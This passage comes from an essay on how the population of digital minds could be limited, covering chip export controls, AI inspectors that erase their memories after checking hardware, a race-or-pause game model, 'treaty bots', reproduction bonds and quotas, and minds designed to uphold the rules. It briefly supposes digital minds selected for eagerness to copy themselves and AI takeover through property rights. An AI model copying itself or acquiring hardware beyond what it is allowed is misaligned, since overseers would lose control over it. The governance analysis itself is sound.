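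Exact copying could also protect restraint. Selection needs differences, and a population copied from one mind that respected a limit would start with few of them. A mind eager to copy itself would also need hardware, which someone has to pay for or let it use. If human owners decide which minds get hardware, the minds that spread will be the ones owners find most useful, even if others are keener to multiply. Selection for eagerness to copy would be strongest among minds that earned their own money and chose how to spend it.

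### How a limit could hold

The chip industry would be fairly easy to police today because it depends heavily on ASML and TSMC. Export controls on China are a partial test of this, since they have kept China's share of AI computing small but have not stopped Huawei's growth. Control would be harder under full automation, when many countries might be able to build the whole supply chain themselves.

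Building plants takes time, which would help inspectors. A group that secretly controlled 1 per cent of the world's chips and doubled its stock every year would need almost seven years to match the rest of the world, even if the rest added no chips. But it could run many minds long before then. At Carlsmith's central figure, 1 per cent of today's chips could run 400,000 minds, and the same chips could run more than 130 million after five years of software improving 3.2-fold a year.

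Inspectors would therefore need to know what computers were running as well as how many there were. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to monitor any hardware capable of running digital minds, including privately owned machines. They suggest using a digital mind as the inspector, with source code that everyone could check beforehand. It could examine everything on a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then erase its memories of the inspection. Wider use of encryption might still make some activities easier to hide.

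States might also agree to a limit out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at almost all economically useful thinking. In the paper's model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

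A simplified version has two evenly matched states. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe costs each state C. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning later, which is worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause and is sure to win unless there is a catastrophe, it can expect

0.85 − 0.15C

This is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 2.3. If both states think a catastrophe would be worse than that, neither gains by racing while the other pauses. But a state that expects its rival to race will race too, because pausing would mean certain defeat without removing the danger. So a joint pause and a race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. In the full model, Roussel and colleagues find that a race is most likely when the two states are nearly level.

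This result carries over to digital minds only if a fast-growing population endangers everyone. If the population made one state rich and powerful without threatening the others' survival, C would be small and states would gain by breaking the agreement. Self-interest is also not enough, because each state would need a way to check that the others had paused.

Limits have some public support. Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Caviola and Saad asked their respondents to rate a ban on creating digital minds until 2040 from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), ignoring whether anyone could enforce it. The median answer was 5, and only 8 of 65 people thought the ban would be bad.

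A dominant power could outgrow its rivals and then cap everyone's growth, including its own, without needing their trust. Bostrom and Shulman think AI could make such an arrangement extremely stable through "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently. Copying these systems exactly would keep them all committed to the same rules.

Rivals of similar strength could also use treaty bots, if they could agree on one. The side with weaker technology might design the bot and the other side inspect it, so that the weaker side wouldn't have to fear a hidden trick. This works only if the weaker side can build a good enough bot.

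### Shulman and Bostrom's proposals on reproduction

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They think societies would soon restrict reproduction, because even a few people using the machine without limit would bankrupt any welfare system. Digital minds raise the same problem. If they had the same right to a basic income as humans, a fund of fixed size would pay each recipient half as much after every doubling of the population.

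They suggest that parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or that the state might issue a fixed quota of permits to reproduce. The creator of a copy might also have to share one vote with it, so that people couldn't win elections by copying themselves.

A bond could do little to slow growth. At Carlsmith's central figure and today's prices, the chips for one mind cost about $17,000. If they last five years and use a kilowatt of power, the mind costs roughly $4,000 a year to run. At 5 per cent interest, a fund of about $80,000 would cover that cost indefinitely. If capital earned 60 per cent a year, as it might in a fast-growing automated economy, $6,700 would be enough for as long as those returns lasted. A quota would limit numbers at any rate of return. Sharing votes would remove a political reason for copying but not the profit motive.

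Bostrom and Shulman add in a later paper that companies and states creating minds for profit may lack the sympathy parents normally feel, so regulators would also have to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would go badly. They suggest that copies made illegally in bulk might receive less political power than similar minds, to reduce the incentive to make such copies.

Humans might be too few and too slow to enforce any of these rules alone. In their 2020 paper, Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the rules, including when they design their successors. Selection would then favor the rules, at least while that majority controlled most of the hardware. The proposal also raises the question of whether it is ethical to design minds to consent. Shulman and Bostrom think it could be, partly because a programmer has to give a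 new mind some preferences and there is no natural default.

Forethought sees a case for letting digital people own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could make it easier for AI to take over. Property rights could also speed up population growth, because a mind with its own money could buy hardware for its copies. A society that granted those rights would have a greater need for a population quota.

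### What could happen and what would happen

Limiting the number of digital minds by law would not change how fast factories could build hardware or how quickly the minds could be copied onto it. Similarly, a one-child law would reduce births without changing how many children women are able to have. A cap on digital minds therefore matters for forecasting their population in 2100, but not for estimating the fastest possible growth.

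Shulman and Bostrom's claim is about possible growth, and a law could be one of the "other constraints" that they expect to end it. The 7 per cent ceiling for humans is also about possible growth, because it ignores how many children people want. Counting political limits on digital minds while ignoring people's preference for small families would make human growth look closer to digital growth than it is.

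The distinction between how fast digital minds could multiply and how fast they would is less clear if a cap is permanent. Once bots built to enforce a treaty controlled every chip plant, nobody living under them could choose fast growth, even though physics and the factories would still allow it.
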